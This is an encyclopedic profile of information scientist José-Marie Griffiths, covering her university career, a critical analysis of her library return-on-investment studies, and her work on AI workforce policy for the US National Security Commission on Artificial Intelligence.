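# José-Marie Griffiths: information scientist, university leader and member of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence

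## Career from University College London to Dakota State University

José-Marie Griffiths is a British-born information scientist and university administrator. From 2015 to 2026 she was president of Dakota State University (DSU), a public university in Madison, South Dakota that specialises in computing and cyber security. She trained in information science, the study of how people produce, organise, find and use information. The field overlaps with librarianship and computing, and Griffiths has worked in both.

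Her career matters to AI policy because it led her to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a 15-member body that Congress created in 2018, and later to the Senate. In July 2023 she moderated a briefing on AI for senators, according to Dakota State University's *DSU President Moderates AI Briefing for All Senators* (2023). That November she gave the Senate agriculture committee written evidence on AI in farming, the *Testimony of Dr. José-Marie Griffiths* (2023). Senator John Thune of South Dakota put her forward for the commission and welcomed her to the November hearing, and the office of the state's other senator, Mike Rounds, publicised the briefing. She came to AI having run large computing operations and studied how people use information. The National Science Board's 2006 profile, *Dr. José-Marie Griffiths*, does not list machine learning among her research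 interests.

### London and King Research

Griffiths earned an honours degree in physics from University College London (UCL) in 1973. She was one of three women to complete it, according to the South Dakota Hall of Fame's *Building a Dynamic Future with Dr. José-Marie Griffiths*, and she changed fields when she found that a career in physics was closed to her.

Sources disagree on the date of her doctorate in information science. The National Science Board has 1977, as does The University Record's *Griffiths nominated to National Commission on Libraries and Information Technology* (1997), published by the University of Michigan. The Dakota State University Archives' *Dr. José-Marie Griffiths records* has 1978, but as a single date for the bachelor's degree and the doctorate together, which looks like a slip. The better date is 1977. A postdoctoral fellowship at UCL in computer science and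 statistics followed. (The Hall of Fame turns those subjects into extra bachelor's degrees, almost certainly a garbled account of the fellowship.)

Griffiths's doctoral thesis simulated searches of a document database. Heine described the method in *Simulation, and simulation experiments*, a chapter in a book on testing search systems. Griffiths generated artificial documents and queries. The program counted the index terms each query shared with each document and retrieved the documents that passed a threshold. It then labelled each retrieved document relevant or irrelevant, in effect by a weighted coin toss. For this split, Griffiths drew on real experiments, a 1974 test on INSPEC, a database of physics and engineering literature, and a European study of veterinary databases.

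Researchers usually judge a search by its precision, the share of retrieved documents that are relevant, and its recall, the share of all relevant documents in the database that are retrieved. Griffiths's simulation could produce only precision figures, because the documents that a search missed were never labelled, so nobody could count the relevant ones among them. Heine also objected that the thesis neither described the coin-toss step in detail nor justified it. His other reservation was that the model ignored the tendency of certain terms to occur together, probably because data were lacking.

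After graduate school, Griffiths moved to the United States to build a research career. She became a vice president of King Research, a company in Rockville, Maryland, that studied libraries and information services. She was responsible for planning, designing and developing information systems.

### Four universities and a chief information officer's budget

Griffiths joined the University of Tennessee in 1989. She directed its School of Information Sciences and was vice chancellor in charge of computing and telecommunications from 1994 to 1996. The University Record called her *acting* vice chancellor, but later biographies omit "acting". Campbell and Wang (1996) reported in the student newspaper that when Michigan hired her, its provost, J. Bernard Machen, singled out how she had involved people across the Tennessee campus in agreeing on a long-range plan and a new structure for computing.

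On 1 September 1996 Griffiths began a much bigger job at the University of Michigan, as chief information officer and executive director of the Information Technology Division. She took over the duties of the division's retired chief operating officer and some of those of a vice provost. According to the National Science Board, she was responsible for the university's spending on information technology, which came to more than $200 million a year. She also founded a centre for academic uses of computing and was the first chair of the Ann Arbor IT Zone, a community group that tried to attract technology companies to the area and keep them there.

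Colligan (1998), in *Campuswide IT plan coming, Griffiths says*, reported her telling the faculty assembly that the medical centre had negotiated a price of about $1,700 for a workstation, while the central campus was soon paying $2,200 for the same machine. Griffiths wanted the university to buy as one customer. She then wrote in to correct the article, which had her favouring a "one-size-fits-all" workstation when she had argued for the opposite. She wanted one contract per vendor, with as many vendors as people needed. She did not dispute the two prices in her letter. They imply a saving of nearly a quarter on each machine, though it is unclear whether the university achieved it.

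Griffiths returned to research in 2001. The University of Pittsburgh's *Pitt's School of Information Sciences Names First Doreen E. Boyce Chair* announced her as the first holder of that professorship, which the Buhl Foundation had endowed in 1998. It also announced her as the first person to run the Sara Fine Institute for Interpersonal Behavior and Technology, a forum on how people fare in a society that depends on technology. Griffiths said that after nine years of administration she could look at how technology affects individuals, groups and communities, including its legal and ethical consequences.

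After three years, in 2004, Griffiths moved to the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill as dean of its School of Information and Library Science. The DSU archives list her as dean there until 2010, but she completed her term in May 2009 and an interim dean served after her, according to Monroe (2010) in *Dr. Gary Marchionini named dean*, the university's announcement of the next dean. At the time of the announcement, the school had 26 faculty members and about 330 graduate students, and *U.S. News & World Report* ranked its master's programme joint first in the country. It is hard to tell how much of that standing Griffiths inherited.

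From 2010 to 2015 she was vice president for academic affairs at Bryant University in Rhode Island, her last post before a presidency.

### National appointments

Alongside these jobs, Griffiths held four federal appointments. President Clinton nominated her to the National Commission on Libraries and Information Science, an independent agency that advised the president and Congress on library policy. The National Science Board lists her service there as 1996 to 2002, but 1996 is the year of her nomination, and the Senate had not yet confirmed her in January 1997. President George W. Bush appointed her to the President's Information Technology Advisory Committee, on which she served from 2003 to 2005. She was a member of the National Science Board, which governs the National Science Foundation, from 2006 to 2012.

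The fourth appointment, to the NSCAI, came in 2018. *The Honorable José-Marie Griffiths, Ph.D*, her official commissioner's biography, which the privacy group EPIC obtained through a public-records request, dates from December of that year and describes the appointment as recent. By then she had been president of DSU for three years, and the commission's work on recruiting and training government staff was closely related to her work in Madison.

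### Dakota State University, 2015–2026

Griffiths took over a university of about 3,000 students. Its president, David Borofsky, had quit unexpectedly in August 2014, the Associated Press reported, and Marysz Rames stood in until Griffiths arrived. Biographical notes differ on which of the two to list as her predecessor. Either is defensible, since Borofsky was the last permanent president but Rames held the office immediately before Griffiths.

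Dakota State University (DSU) already had strong cyber programmes when Griffiths became president in 2015. South Dakota's legislature had given the former teachers' college a computing mission in 1984. The National Security Agency (NSA) recognised its teaching of information security in 2004, and its students came second in the national collegiate cyber defence competition in 2013. Griffiths told the Associated Press that the university's strength in "high tech and informatics programs" first drew her to it. Any credit for her presidency therefore depends on what DSU added after 2015.

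In October 2019 Dakota State University (DSU) opened the Madison Cyber Labs, an $18 million building with open workspaces, secure rooms for classified research and more than a dozen faculty-led laboratories for work such as digital forensics and the security of internet-connected devices. When the South Dakota Board of Regents, which governs the state's six public universities, announced the end of Griffiths's presidency, it credited her with winning "significant federal and state investments" for research and training, but did not give amounts. The computing college and the athletics complex, whose stadium opened in 2024, are named after Miles Beacom, a private donor and DSU graduate who runs the credit-card company PREMIER Bankcard.

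The degrees are stronger evidence. The South Dakota Board of Regents' *Factbook Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) lists 402 awards in computer and information sciences at DSU in the 2025 academic year, out of 643 in all subjects. The same category adds up to 659 across the Board's six universities, so DSU accounts for about three in five of these awards and about seven in ten of the bachelor's degrees. It also awarded 36 doctorates that year, all in computing. The NSA now recognises DSU programmes in cyber defence, cyber operations and cyber research. DSU is clearly the main place to study computing in South Dakota, but the Factbook does not cover universities in other states, so its figures are not enough to judge whether DSU is a "national leader", as the Regents put it.

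Enrolment also grew, mostly after 2022. The university had 3,190 students in autumn 2016 and 3,241 in autumn 2022. By 2025 it had 3,842, a record according to Dakota State University's *DSU announces record-high enrollment* (2025). *South Dakota public university enrollment drop includes fewer undergrad and international students* (Huber, 2026) reported that the total reached 3,975 in September 2026, just after Griffiths left the presidency, while enrolment across the state system as a whole fell.

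| | DSU | All six state universities |
|---|---|---|
| Students, autumn 2021 | 3,219 | 33,445 |
| Students, autumn 2025 | 3,842 | 36,091 |
| Students, autumn 2026 | 3,975 | 35,797 |
| New full-time students of 2024 back at the same university a year later | 68.1% | 78.7% |
| Entrants of 2019 with a bachelor's degree after four years | 37.0% | 42.8% |
| Entrants of 2019 with a bachelor's degree after six years | 46.9% | 56.8% |

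Most of DSU's enrolment growth came from students other than traditional eighteen-year-olds on campus. The number of graduate students rose from 346 in 2016 to 867 in 2026, accounting for about two-thirds of the total increase. In autumn 2025, 2,462 students studied only online and 1,319 on campus, and there were 379 first-time freshmen, compared with 380 the year before. The number of high-school pupils taking DSU courses for credit rose by about 35% between 2021–22 and 2024–25, but Northern State University, which has no cyber mission, had the same percentage increase.

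Headcounts can overstate the size of a university with many online students, because a student taking one course counts as a whole person. The Regents also publish full-time equivalents, which convert credit hours into full-time students. On that measure DSU had only 2,340 students in 2025, but the number had grown by 18% since 2021, against 7% for the system. DSU therefore did grow, though mainly outside Madison.

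### Job placement and graduation

Dakota State University reported a placement rate of 99.7% for the class of 2022 in *DSU placement rates at 99.7%* (2023). The rate was already 99% among survey respondents for the class of 2017, according to the university's *New data show DSU placement at 99 percent* (2018).

The 99.7% placement rate counts graduates who report volunteer work, military service or further study as well as those who report jobs. In other years, the university has specified that part-time jobs count. The rate includes only graduates whose outcomes the university knows.

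Dakota State University's *Trojan Graduate Outcomes* reports a 99.1% placement rate for undergraduates in the class of 2024. Of those who answered the survey, 80.9% were employed, 16.7% were continuing their education, 0.8% were still looking for work and 1.6% were not looking. The first two groups total 97.6%. Allowing for rounding, this matches the published rate only if graduates who were not looking are excluded (97.6 divided by 98.4 is about 99.2%). Since 85.3% of the class responded, the survey confirms jobs for about 69 of every 100 graduates and further study for about 14. The outcomes of nearly 15 are unknown, though many of them presumably have jobs too.

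None of this makes the claim dishonest, because the response rates are good and very few respondents say they are looking for work. Dakota State University's *DSU maintains placement rates of 98% and 100% for 2020* (2021) reports response rates of 90% for undergraduates and 93% for graduate students in the class of 2020, well above the 65% target set by a national association of colleges and employers. But a placement figure of this kind can hardly fall much below the high nineties, which limits what it can show about a university's quality.

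State data cannot be used to check it either. The Regents track graduates through South Dakota's unemployment-insurance records and publish combined results for the six universities. In the latest year, 74% of graduates from South Dakota and 27% of those from elsewhere had jobs in the state. The records leave out anyone who works in another state or for a federal agency, so they miss DSU graduates at the US Department of Defense, which the university names among its graduates' employers.

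The placement survey's larger omission is everyone who never graduates. Of the 397 students who started a bachelor's degree at DSU full-time in autumn 2019, straight from school, 186 (47%) had earned one there within six years. Of the six universities, only Black Hills State University had a lower rate. DSU also kept the smallest share of its 2024 freshmen, though its retention rate rises to 73.4%, about level with Black Hills and Northern, if students who moved to a sister university count as retained. These cohorts are small and leave out the online, transfer and graduate students who make up so much of DSU, but they cover the students for whom a 99.7% placement rate is most likely to be a selling point.

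Low graduation rates had become a political issue in the state. *How to improve higher education*, a column in the Hill City Prevailer News apparently written by the governor, complained that fewer than half of students were graduating and challenged the Regents to raise the rate to 65% by 2028. The column criticized the whole system, not Griffiths, but DSU's six-year graduation rate is 18 points below that target.

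### From president to chancellor

In October 2025 Griffiths announced that she would step down as president after the 2025–26 academic year. She would stay on as chancellor, a post the university created to support its cyber programmes at national level, and she described the role as an ambassador's. Tim Rave, president of the Board of Regents, said she had "transformed Dakota State University into a nationally respected leader" in cyber education and research. Such praise is common when a president steps down, and much of the published praise for Griffiths comes from people with a stake in the university. Beacom, who interviewed her for the Hall of Fame's admiring profile, sits on both the Board of Regents and the board of the DSU Foundation.

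The Regents named John Ballard the university's 24th president in March 2026, and he took office in June. Amazing Madison's *Ellsworth named DSU VP for Human Resources* (2026) reported that by August he had a cabinet and was adding to it. Griffiths, now chancellor, no longer runs the campus but continues the part of her job that involves the federal government.

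## Measuring what libraries and information services are worth

Much of Griffiths's research examined how to measure the value of libraries, which lend for free and so have no price to indicate their worth. She and Donald W. King, a statistician and her long-time co-author, argued that researchers can still estimate this value in money by finding out how people use the service and what they would do without it. In *Outcomes and impacts, dollars and sense*, Griffiths (2018) noted that return on investment, the benefit obtained for each dollar spent, is a common measure in business. She and King applied it to libraries.

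Few people would dispute the general idea, but the numbers are a problem because they depend heavily on which question the interviewer asks users.

### What scientists saved by reading

King Research developed the approach by studying government scientists. In 1982 King, Griffiths, Nancy Roderer and Robert Wiederkehr estimated the value of the Energy Data Base for the US Department of Energy's Technical Information Center, which supplied research literature to the department's scientists. The scientists estimated that reading a technical report saved an average of about $1,280, and they reported some saving from about three-quarters of their readings.

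The company then repeated the study for the Defense Technical Information Center (DTIC), which distributes military research reports. Griffiths did not write this second study, but *The Use and Value of Defense Technical Information Center Products and Services* (Roderer, King and Brouard, 1983) explains the company's method in detail. Interviewers telephoned scientists and engineers and asked about the last technical report each had read. A question about the last report is easier to answer than one about a typical report, and the answers give something close to a random sample of readings.

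Roderer and colleagues estimated the value of each reading of a report in two ways. The first was the time and money readers spent finding, obtaining and reading the report, on the reasoning that it must be worth at least that much to them. This averaged $44.80, including $28.60 for reading time. The second was the saving to the reader's employer in labour, equipment and supplies, which readers estimated at $4,700 on average, about a hundred times as much.

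They also estimated what users would lose if DTIC's search services closed. They cautiously assumed that scientists would not spend more on searching and reading than before, so they would read less if searching became more expensive. Readers of one printed bulletin of abstracts spent $74.9 million a year on 1.5 million readings, at $49.90 each. With the best substitute, each reading would cost $75.40, and the same money would cover only about a million. They therefore valued the bulletin at about $25 million, based on the half-million readings that would be lost.

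| DTIC study, 1982 figures | Readings | Value by what readers spent | Value by what readers said they saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All readings of Defense Department reports | 12.4 million | $556 million | $58 billion |
| Readings found through DTIC's search services | 8.2 million | $367 million | $37.5 billion |
| Readings lost if users had to rely on substitutes | 1.7 million | $77 million | $8.3 billion |

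Depending on the question asked, DTIC's search services were worth $77 million a year or $37.5 billion, almost 500 times as much. The low figure is much more believable because it covers only what would be lost without the services and is based on what readers spent rather than on their guesses about work they never had to do.

Added together, the guesses are hard to believe. Roderer and colleagues estimated that the Defense Department spent $15.2 billion on research in 1982, so the reported savings from reading were nearly four times the research budget. Each researcher cost $99,000 a year and was reportedly saving about $370,000. Repeating old experiments could cost more than the entire budget, but the department would never have spent the extra $43 billion. It would have done less research, or worse research, and the survey did not measure that loss. Several readers may also have claimed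 the same avoided experiment. One respondent mentioned a possible saving of $100,000 on a contract that the firm had not yet won.

DTIC's own staff made the telephone calls, which probably pushed the estimates up. Scientists had little reason to give a low number when the service that supplied the reports asked how much money those reports had saved.

Roderer and colleagues called their estimates conservative because they left out other benefits of reading, such as better decisions. This is a fair defence of the $77 million estimate. It is a much weaker defence of the $58 billion estimate, which is in doubt because of what they included.

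*Special libraries* (Griffiths and King, 1993) covers the libraries that companies and other organisations run for their own staff. It includes chapters on how professionals use documents and on the effects of library services. The Special Libraries Association published the book. By then, organisations with an interest in libraries typically paid for or published this research on what libraries were worth.

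### From a library visit to a return per dollar

For public libraries, Griffiths and King put more weight on the next-best source. Interviewers asked visitors why they last came, how long the visit took and what they spent on travel. They then asked what the visitors would have done if there were no public library. People who named another source estimated the time and money it would have taken. The library's benefit to the user is how much more time and money the other source would have taken than the library visit.

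In an invented example, a town spends $100,000 a year on its library, and residents make 10,000 one-hour visits. The researchers value an hour of residents' time at $20. For 8,000 of the visits, people say they would otherwise have gone elsewhere, spending two hours and $10, or $50 in all. The library saves them $30 a visit, or $240,000 a year. For the other 2,000 visits, people would have gone without the information and lost the $15 it saved them each time, which adds $30,000. The total benefit is $270,000, or $2.70 for each dollar the town spends.

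If people made an honest mistake and overestimated the trip elsewhere by half an hour, the saving would fall to $20 a visit and the return would fall by nearly a third, to $1.90.

In *Taxpayer Return on Investment in Florida Public Libraries*, Griffiths, King and colleagues (2004) made this calculation for a whole state. The State Library and Archives of Florida commissioned the work and paid for it with federal library money. The team surveyed 169 organisations, as well as 2,388 adults by telephone and in 17 libraries. The main finding was a return of $6.54 for every dollar.

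Pennsylvania's Office of Commonwealth Libraries then commissioned a similar study from the University of North Carolina, where Griffiths was dean of the library school. *Taxpayer Return-on-Investment (ROI) in Pennsylvania Public Libraries* (Griffiths, King and Aerni, 2007) estimated a return of $5.50 for each tax dollar spent on the libraries. The study drew on 1,128 telephone interviews, 2,614 visitors to 19 libraries, 226 librarians in other organisations and 112 public libraries.

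| $ million a year | Florida | Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|
| What users would spend on alternatives | 4,050 | 1,647 |
| What they already spend to use the library | 1,720 | 683 |
| Extra cost without libraries | 2,332 | 964 |
| Savings lost by users who would go without | 155 | 84 |
| Library pay, purchases and related local spending | 447 | 329 |
| Total benefit | 2,934 | 1,377 |
| Funding | 449 | 249 |
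| Return per dollar | $6.54 | $5.50 |

The two returns are not directly comparable because Florida's funding figure includes grants, fees and fines, while Pennsylvania's includes only taxes. If Florida's figure also included only taxes, its return would be about $6.80.

### Would people really use the alternative?

Griffiths and colleagues calculated these returns by estimating what it would cost users to replace the library, but both reports confusingly call this method contingent valuation. That term normally means asking people what they would pay for an unpriced service, or what they would accept to give it up. *Worth Their Weight* (Imholz and Arns, 2007), a review of 17 library studies, defines it that way.

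An advantage of this approach is that most people have a better idea of how long a trip to a bookshop takes than of how much extra tax they would pay for a library. But the question is still hypothetical, so it raises the same doubt that some economists have about contingent valuation, which is that people do not always act as they tell interviewers they would.

Whether users would really pay for the alternative matters because Griffiths and colleagues claimed that the true return in Florida is "at least" $6.54. If someone would spend $50 on the alternative, the library saves that person the extra cost. If the person would give up on seeing the price, the loss without the library is smaller, because the information was not worth $50 to them. The extra cost of the alternative is therefore the most that a user can lose on a given visit. The DTIC study had allowed for this by holding spending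 fixed and letting the number of readings fall, whereas the Florida study accepted what people said they would do.

Depending on their purpose, Florida users said they would look elsewhere for 74% to 97% of uses, but they could name the other source for only 36% to 90%. Griffiths and colleagues cautiously priced only the sources that people could name. They also put no price on the roughly 25 million visits by schoolchildren who came to study or do homework, because they interviewed only adults; ethics approval for interviewing children would have delayed the work. These omissions lower the estimate, and they may well be large, but the result is still not a minimum because nobody knows whether they outweigh the exaggeration.

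Researchers must also choose how to value an hour. In Pennsylvania, Griffiths and colleagues varied the value with the purpose of the visit, and noted that using the median income of library users would have raised the return from $5.50 to $5.80. That small difference is somewhat reassuring, but the number of hours is less certain, and their summary does not include a similar test of it.

The method is weakest at valuing enjoyment, because it counts the money a reader saves by borrowing a novel instead of buying it but not the pleasure of reading it. Floridians used their libraries 19.2 million times a year for recreation, more than for any other purpose. The report gives the net benefit of this use as $136,000, but this must be an error for $136 million, since it also gives an average of $7.10 per recreational use. Even the corrected figure is only about 2% of the $6 billion the report gives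 as the libraries' total direct benefit.

Even so, reviewers have judged this part of the work most favorably. Maine State Library's *Private Value (or Direct Benefits) to Library Users* calls it "a solid approach" and endorses the narrower Florida ratio of 5.2 to 1, which counts only the extra cost of alternatives relative to funding.

### Spending counted as benefit

The rest of the $6.54 is harder to defend. Griffiths and colleagues counted $241 million in library staff pay as a benefit because employees would lose it if the libraries closed. They also added $105 million that libraries spent with Florida businesses and $101 million of "halo" spending, the money that visitors spend in nearby shops and restaurants, after assuming from a British study of a library closure that 23% of it would be lost.

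But the funding pays for staff and purchases, so the calculation counts the same spending as both a cost and a benefit. A Florida library that nobody visited would still show a return of 77 cents on the dollar from paying its staff and suppliers. In Pennsylvania, where pay and local purchases came to $248 million against $249 million in taxes, a library with no visitors would roughly break even.

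Griffiths and colleagues conceded that the unemployment might last only "for some time". If the state spent the money on something else, other people would earn it. Excluding the local spending lowers the return from $6.54 to about $5.50 in Florida and from $5.50 to about $4.20 in Pennsylvania. These returns are still high, and they are the better figures to quote, along with the doubts about the alternative.

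The Florida team also used a commercial model of the state economy, REMI, which traces how spending in one industry affects others. In the model, they moved $443 million of public money from libraries to other government activities and projected the effects from 2004 to 2035. The projected losses for Florida were $5.6 billion in wages and 68,700 jobs. From this they calculated that each public dollar spent on libraries raised wages by $12.66 and the state's output by $9.08.

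Maine State Library's *Taxpayer Return on Investment in Florida Public Libraries* rejects this outright. It argues that such models work for money from outside a region, such as tourists' spending, but that most library funding is local and residents would have spent it locally anyway. This is not quite fair to the Florida team, whose analysis shifted the money to other public services rather than removing it.

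The model's results have worse problems and are best ignored. Wages rise by more than the state's total output does, although wages are part of output. The authors add the two increases, subtract the $443 million and report a benefit of $9.2 billion, which counts the wages twice. They also seem to divide three decades of effects by one year's funding, which would explain the estimate that libraries create a job for about every $6,450.

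The $6.54 comes from the surveys and the libraries' accounts, so it does not depend on the model. Imholz and Arns confused the two in their review.

### Who wanted the number, and what it did

Florida kept commissioning studies. The Florida Department of State's *Return on Investment* gives a return of $10.18 for 2013 and a cost per job created of $2,574, which is even less plausible than the figure for 2004. In *Florida's Public Libraries*, a study published by the department, University of Florida economists Girson, Kaplan and Sandoval (2021) again treated library purchases from Florida suppliers as a contribution to the state economy.

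Other states borrowed the approach. Wyoming State Library (2020) quotes the director of the Library Research Service, an office that studies libraries in Colorado, as saying that most libraries there returned about $5 for every $1, using a method similar to Florida's and Pennsylvania's. Library Research Service's *Summary of Recent Public Library Return on Investment Studies* lists returns elsewhere of about $4 to $10. Studies that share a method also share its errors, so the agreement on about $5 is weaker evidence than it seems. Imholz and Arns found that results from different methods can't properly be compared.

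Nearly everyone who paid for these studies stood to gain from a high estimate. After the Pennsylvania study came out, the state's library association wrote an article, *ROI study proves public libraries' worth*, for libraries to print in their newsletters. It said that librarians had long called libraries a bargain and "now they have the numbers to prove it". The association planned to publicise the result with the state office that had commissioned the study. Even the 2007 review came from an advocacy group, Americans for Libraries Council, and Griffiths had taken part in the forum behind it.

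None of this shows that Griffiths and King distorted their results. They published the components, so anyone can recalculate the return without staff pay, and some of their choices lowered it. A sponsor's interest probably affected which number people repeated more than it affected the results. The Florida report also contains the 5.2 to 1 ratio that Maine's reviewers preferred, but its headline figure was $6.54.

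By 2007 Griffiths's school in North Carolina was building a free calculator, with a 27-question survey, to let individual libraries work out their own return. It is unclear whether such figures help libraries win money. A library consortium in Suffolk County, New York, published a return of $3.87 per dollar, calculated by a different method, and had its best year for state aid the year after. Imholz and Arns also describe the Mastic-Moriches-Shirley Community Library, in the same county, which published a return of about three to one a few weeks before a vote on a $34.8 million building bond. Voters rejected the bond, with 2,250 of about 3,000 voting no.

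The library's director thought the bond had conflicted with the local schools' need for building money. This kind of return on investment doesn't help with that choice, because it compares having the library with having none. The voters had to decide whether to enlarge a library they already had, and they had no figure for what the schools would have done with the same money.

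## Recruiting and training AI staff for the US government

Griffiths again relied on interviews at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) to find out why the US government had so few people who understood AI. Senator John Thune, then chairman of the Senate commerce committee, selected her for the commission on 16 November 2018. According to his office's *Thune Selects Dakota State University President Griffiths to Serve* (2018), she had testified to the committee several times and was keen to develop "a tech-enabled workforce".

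Congress had asked the commission how the country should develop AI for its security and defence. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and its members included executives of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, all of which sell computing services to the government. Griffiths chaired its group on the workforce. The commission delivered its final report in March 2021 and closed that October.

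### Why agencies fail to adopt AI

Griffiths presented her group's case to a House armed services subcommittee on 17 September 2020. The transcript is in the House Armed Services Committee's *Interim Review of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Effort* (2021). She said that when organisations fail to adopt AI, it is "almost always" because they lack qualified engineers and senior leaders with the right education. Agencies that couldn't buy the software they needed often had contracting staff who knew too little about it, she said, and those that struggled to manage data had often failed to train people for the task. She also argued that agencies could make only small changes to their own workforce rules, so larger changes required Congress to act.

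Her group had held 11 working-group meetings and interviewed more than 150 specialists in AI and personnel from government, business and universities. Such interviews are a good way to find out how hiring goes wrong, because a personnel officer can explain which rule held up a job offer. If officers in several agencies complain about the same rule, they have identified a problem for Congress to fix.

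But interviews can't support "almost always". The group would have needed a sample of AI projects, including successful ones, and a way to compare the people who worked on them. Specialists in AI and personnel are also the most likely to think that staff are the problem.

Robert Work, the commission's vice chairman, gave what looks like a counterexample at the same hearing. When he was deputy secretary of defense, the department set up Project Maven to have computers analyse surveillance video. The head of the project told him that the work couldn't go ahead because the data needed to train the algorithms was classified. Work asked what would happen if the department declassified the data, and doing so turned out to be easy and harmless. The project had been held up by a rule, and it needed someone senior enough to change that rule.

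Griffiths could reply that senior leaders are part of the workforce, and that Maven needed one who asked the right question. This is fair, but if "workforce" includes everyone from programmers to the deputy secretary, almost any failure is a workforce failure. Her claim is then hard to disprove and not very useful for deciding what to fix first.

Agencies can remove some obstacles to recruiting, such as faulty email, without a new law from Congress. Schmidt told the subcommittee that many people were willing to work for the government at low salaries, but that it drove them crazy when an offer took three months or their email didn't work. ExecutiveGov reported that the NSCAI and two other commissions also asked congressional committees to promote flexible hiring through existing authorities.

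The NSCAI (2020) released an agenda for one of the workforce meetings. Speakers from Carnegie Mellon University and a government scholarship scheme were to discuss how to attract talent, and federal personnel officials were to explain hiring rules and pay. McKinsey, Lockheed Martin and Booz Allen Hamilton were to describe how they hired and trained their own AI staff. These companies know the subject well, but they also sell skills to the government that its own staff lack.

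The agenda is public because the privacy group EPIC sued the commission, Schmidt and the Defense Department in September 2019. The commission had met in private and published few details of its meetings. A federal judge ruled that December that it had to answer requests for records, and in June 2020 that it also had to open its meetings to the public. The two sides settled in July 2021, according to Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021).

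### Seven kinds of AI worker

Griffiths wanted the government to train many people besides programmers. The commission drew up a workforce model with the Defense Innovation Board, which advised the Defense Department on technology, and the department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. The model has three technical roles and four others.

| Role | Work | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| AI expert | Leads design and oversees testing | Equivalent of a PhD |
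| AI developer | Prepares data and trains models | Roughly an associate or bachelor's degree |
| Deployment specialist | Installs and maintains systems, manages data sets | Technical certificate |
| End user | Uses AI in everyday work | Normal training on each system |
| Junior leader | Works out what a unit needs and oversees its use of AI | Basics of data and of how AI goes wrong |
| Senior leader | Sets goals and manages experts' careers | Basics and ethics of AI, how teams develop software |
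| Support staff | Hire people, buy systems, give legal advice | Enough knowledge to judge applicants, products and contracts |

The developer row probably matters most in practice. If much of the technical work needs a bachelor's degree or less, the government can train its own employees to do it, and it has to compete with companies for fewer people with doctorates.

The model didn't include an estimate of how many of each kind of worker the government needed; departments were to decide this themselves. The commissioners told the subcommittee that there was a "severe shortage" of AI knowledge in government, but gave no figure. Without these numbers, it is hard to judge how much any of their proposals would have helped.

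Griffiths said that the government didn't know what talent it already had, and that even the armed forces had no real record of who could write code. She wanted them to test recruits for computational thinking, roughly the ability to break a problem into steps that a computer can carry out. Such a test would find people who could learn AI work, including some who had never programmed.

Representative Lori Trahan asked why AI staff should be separate from cyber security staff, since departments tended to lump the two together. Griffiths, the president of a university known for cyber security, answered that both fields start from computer science but then split. She said that cyber has a clear mission of its own and that universities train people for the two fields in very different ways. She wanted AI to get proper attention too, without taking anything away from cyber programmes.

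Griffiths wanted only a limited separation between AI and cyber staff. The NSCAI also wanted to add AI posts to the Cyber Excepted Service, a Defense Department personnel system with more flexible hiring and pay. This is sensible, because AI and cyber staff can share a hiring system even if they need different training, and a completely new system would have been slow to set up. Griffiths told Nextgov's podcast *Critical Update* in December 2020 that "we can't wait several years to stand up new career fields".

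Representative Anthony Brown raised the problem of biased systems, citing a federal study in which face recognition was 10 to 100 times more likely to misidentify African-American and Asian faces than white ones. Griffiths replied that developers should design algorithms to avoid bias and test them in many situations, and that the government should recruit a workforce that represents the population. She recalled that General Motors had changed its minivans after bringing in women to help design them. Her group was also looking at schools and at ways into AI work without a college degree.

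Testing is the stronger part of this answer. A more varied team may think of a problem that others miss, as Griffiths's minivan story suggests, but error rates like those Brown cited come from running a system on many faces and counting the mistakes. Griffiths didn't say how large a difference in error rates should stop an agency from using a system, which is harder to decide.

### Seven provisions and what became of them

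Griffiths asked Congress to keep seven workforce provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2021, the yearly defence policy law. Each was in the House or Senate draft. Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Written Testimony*, which Griffiths also signed, explained what they were for:

- AI courses for personnel staff, so that they could recruit better.
- Unclassified workspaces, where new employees could start work while they waited for a security clearance.
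- A trial in which applicants for technical jobs would submit samples of their work, because many programmers are self-taught and have unimpressive résumés.
- A system to record and reward completed AI training.
- Part-time research jobs in government laboratories for university faculty.
- More exchanges of staff between the Defense Department and technology companies.
- Computational thinking in the armed forces' aptitude test.

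The NDAA became law on 1 January 2021, when Congress overrode a presidential veto, according to Kapp, Mendez and Torreon's *FY2021 National Defense Authorization Act*. The act included at least two of the seven provisions, both as temporary trials.

One was the trial of work samples, the text of which is in ETO AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, as *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title II, Section 247*. The Defense Department had to run the trial in its AI centre, its digital service and at least one part of each military department. It covered only jobs already eligible for direct hiring, which is faster than the usual federal competition. Within two years of starting, the department had to report whether samples sped up hiring and whether managers were satisfied with the people hired. Such a report is better evidence than interviews can provide. The authority for the trial expired on 1 January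 2026.

The other provision was weaker than it sounded at the hearing. According to ETO AGORA's *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title II, Section 248*, the department had to offer a list of approved online courses, record who finished them and give people some incentive to do so. But the courses were voluntary, and people had to take them outside working hours. They probably appealed most to people who were already interested, and did less for the senior leaders and contracting staff who worried Griffiths. The provision expired on 1 October 2024.

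Congress passed other laws that were in line with her group's argument. A December 2020 law, listed in the U.S. Code as *Update of Occupational Series for Artificial Intelligence*, gave the Office of Personnel Management 18 months to create a federal job category for AI or improve an existing one. *Public Law 117–207* (2022) required AI training for staff who buy goods and services for the government, one of the support roles in the workforce model. The Chance to Compete Act, passed in 2024, goes further than the trial of work samples. It requires agencies to prefer tests of job skills where practicable, according to a summary by the Social Security Administration.

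It is unclear how much of this was due to Griffiths. The evidence for her influence is strongest for the NDAA provisions, because the House took them from the commission's recommendations and she argued for them in person. The later laws had other sponsors and causes, and Congress might well have passed them without her.

### A federal college for technologists

Griffiths described the smaller reforms at the hearing, and another commissioner, Mignon Clyburn, presented the two larger proposals. Both came from the commission as a whole.

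The first was a US Digital Service Academy, a federal college modelled on the military academies. Students would take a technical degree, spend their summers as interns in government and business, and then owe the government five years of civilian work. Federal News Network reported that they would go through the security clearance process while studying and start work at GS-7, a junior federal pay grade. Agencies would state each year what skills they needed.

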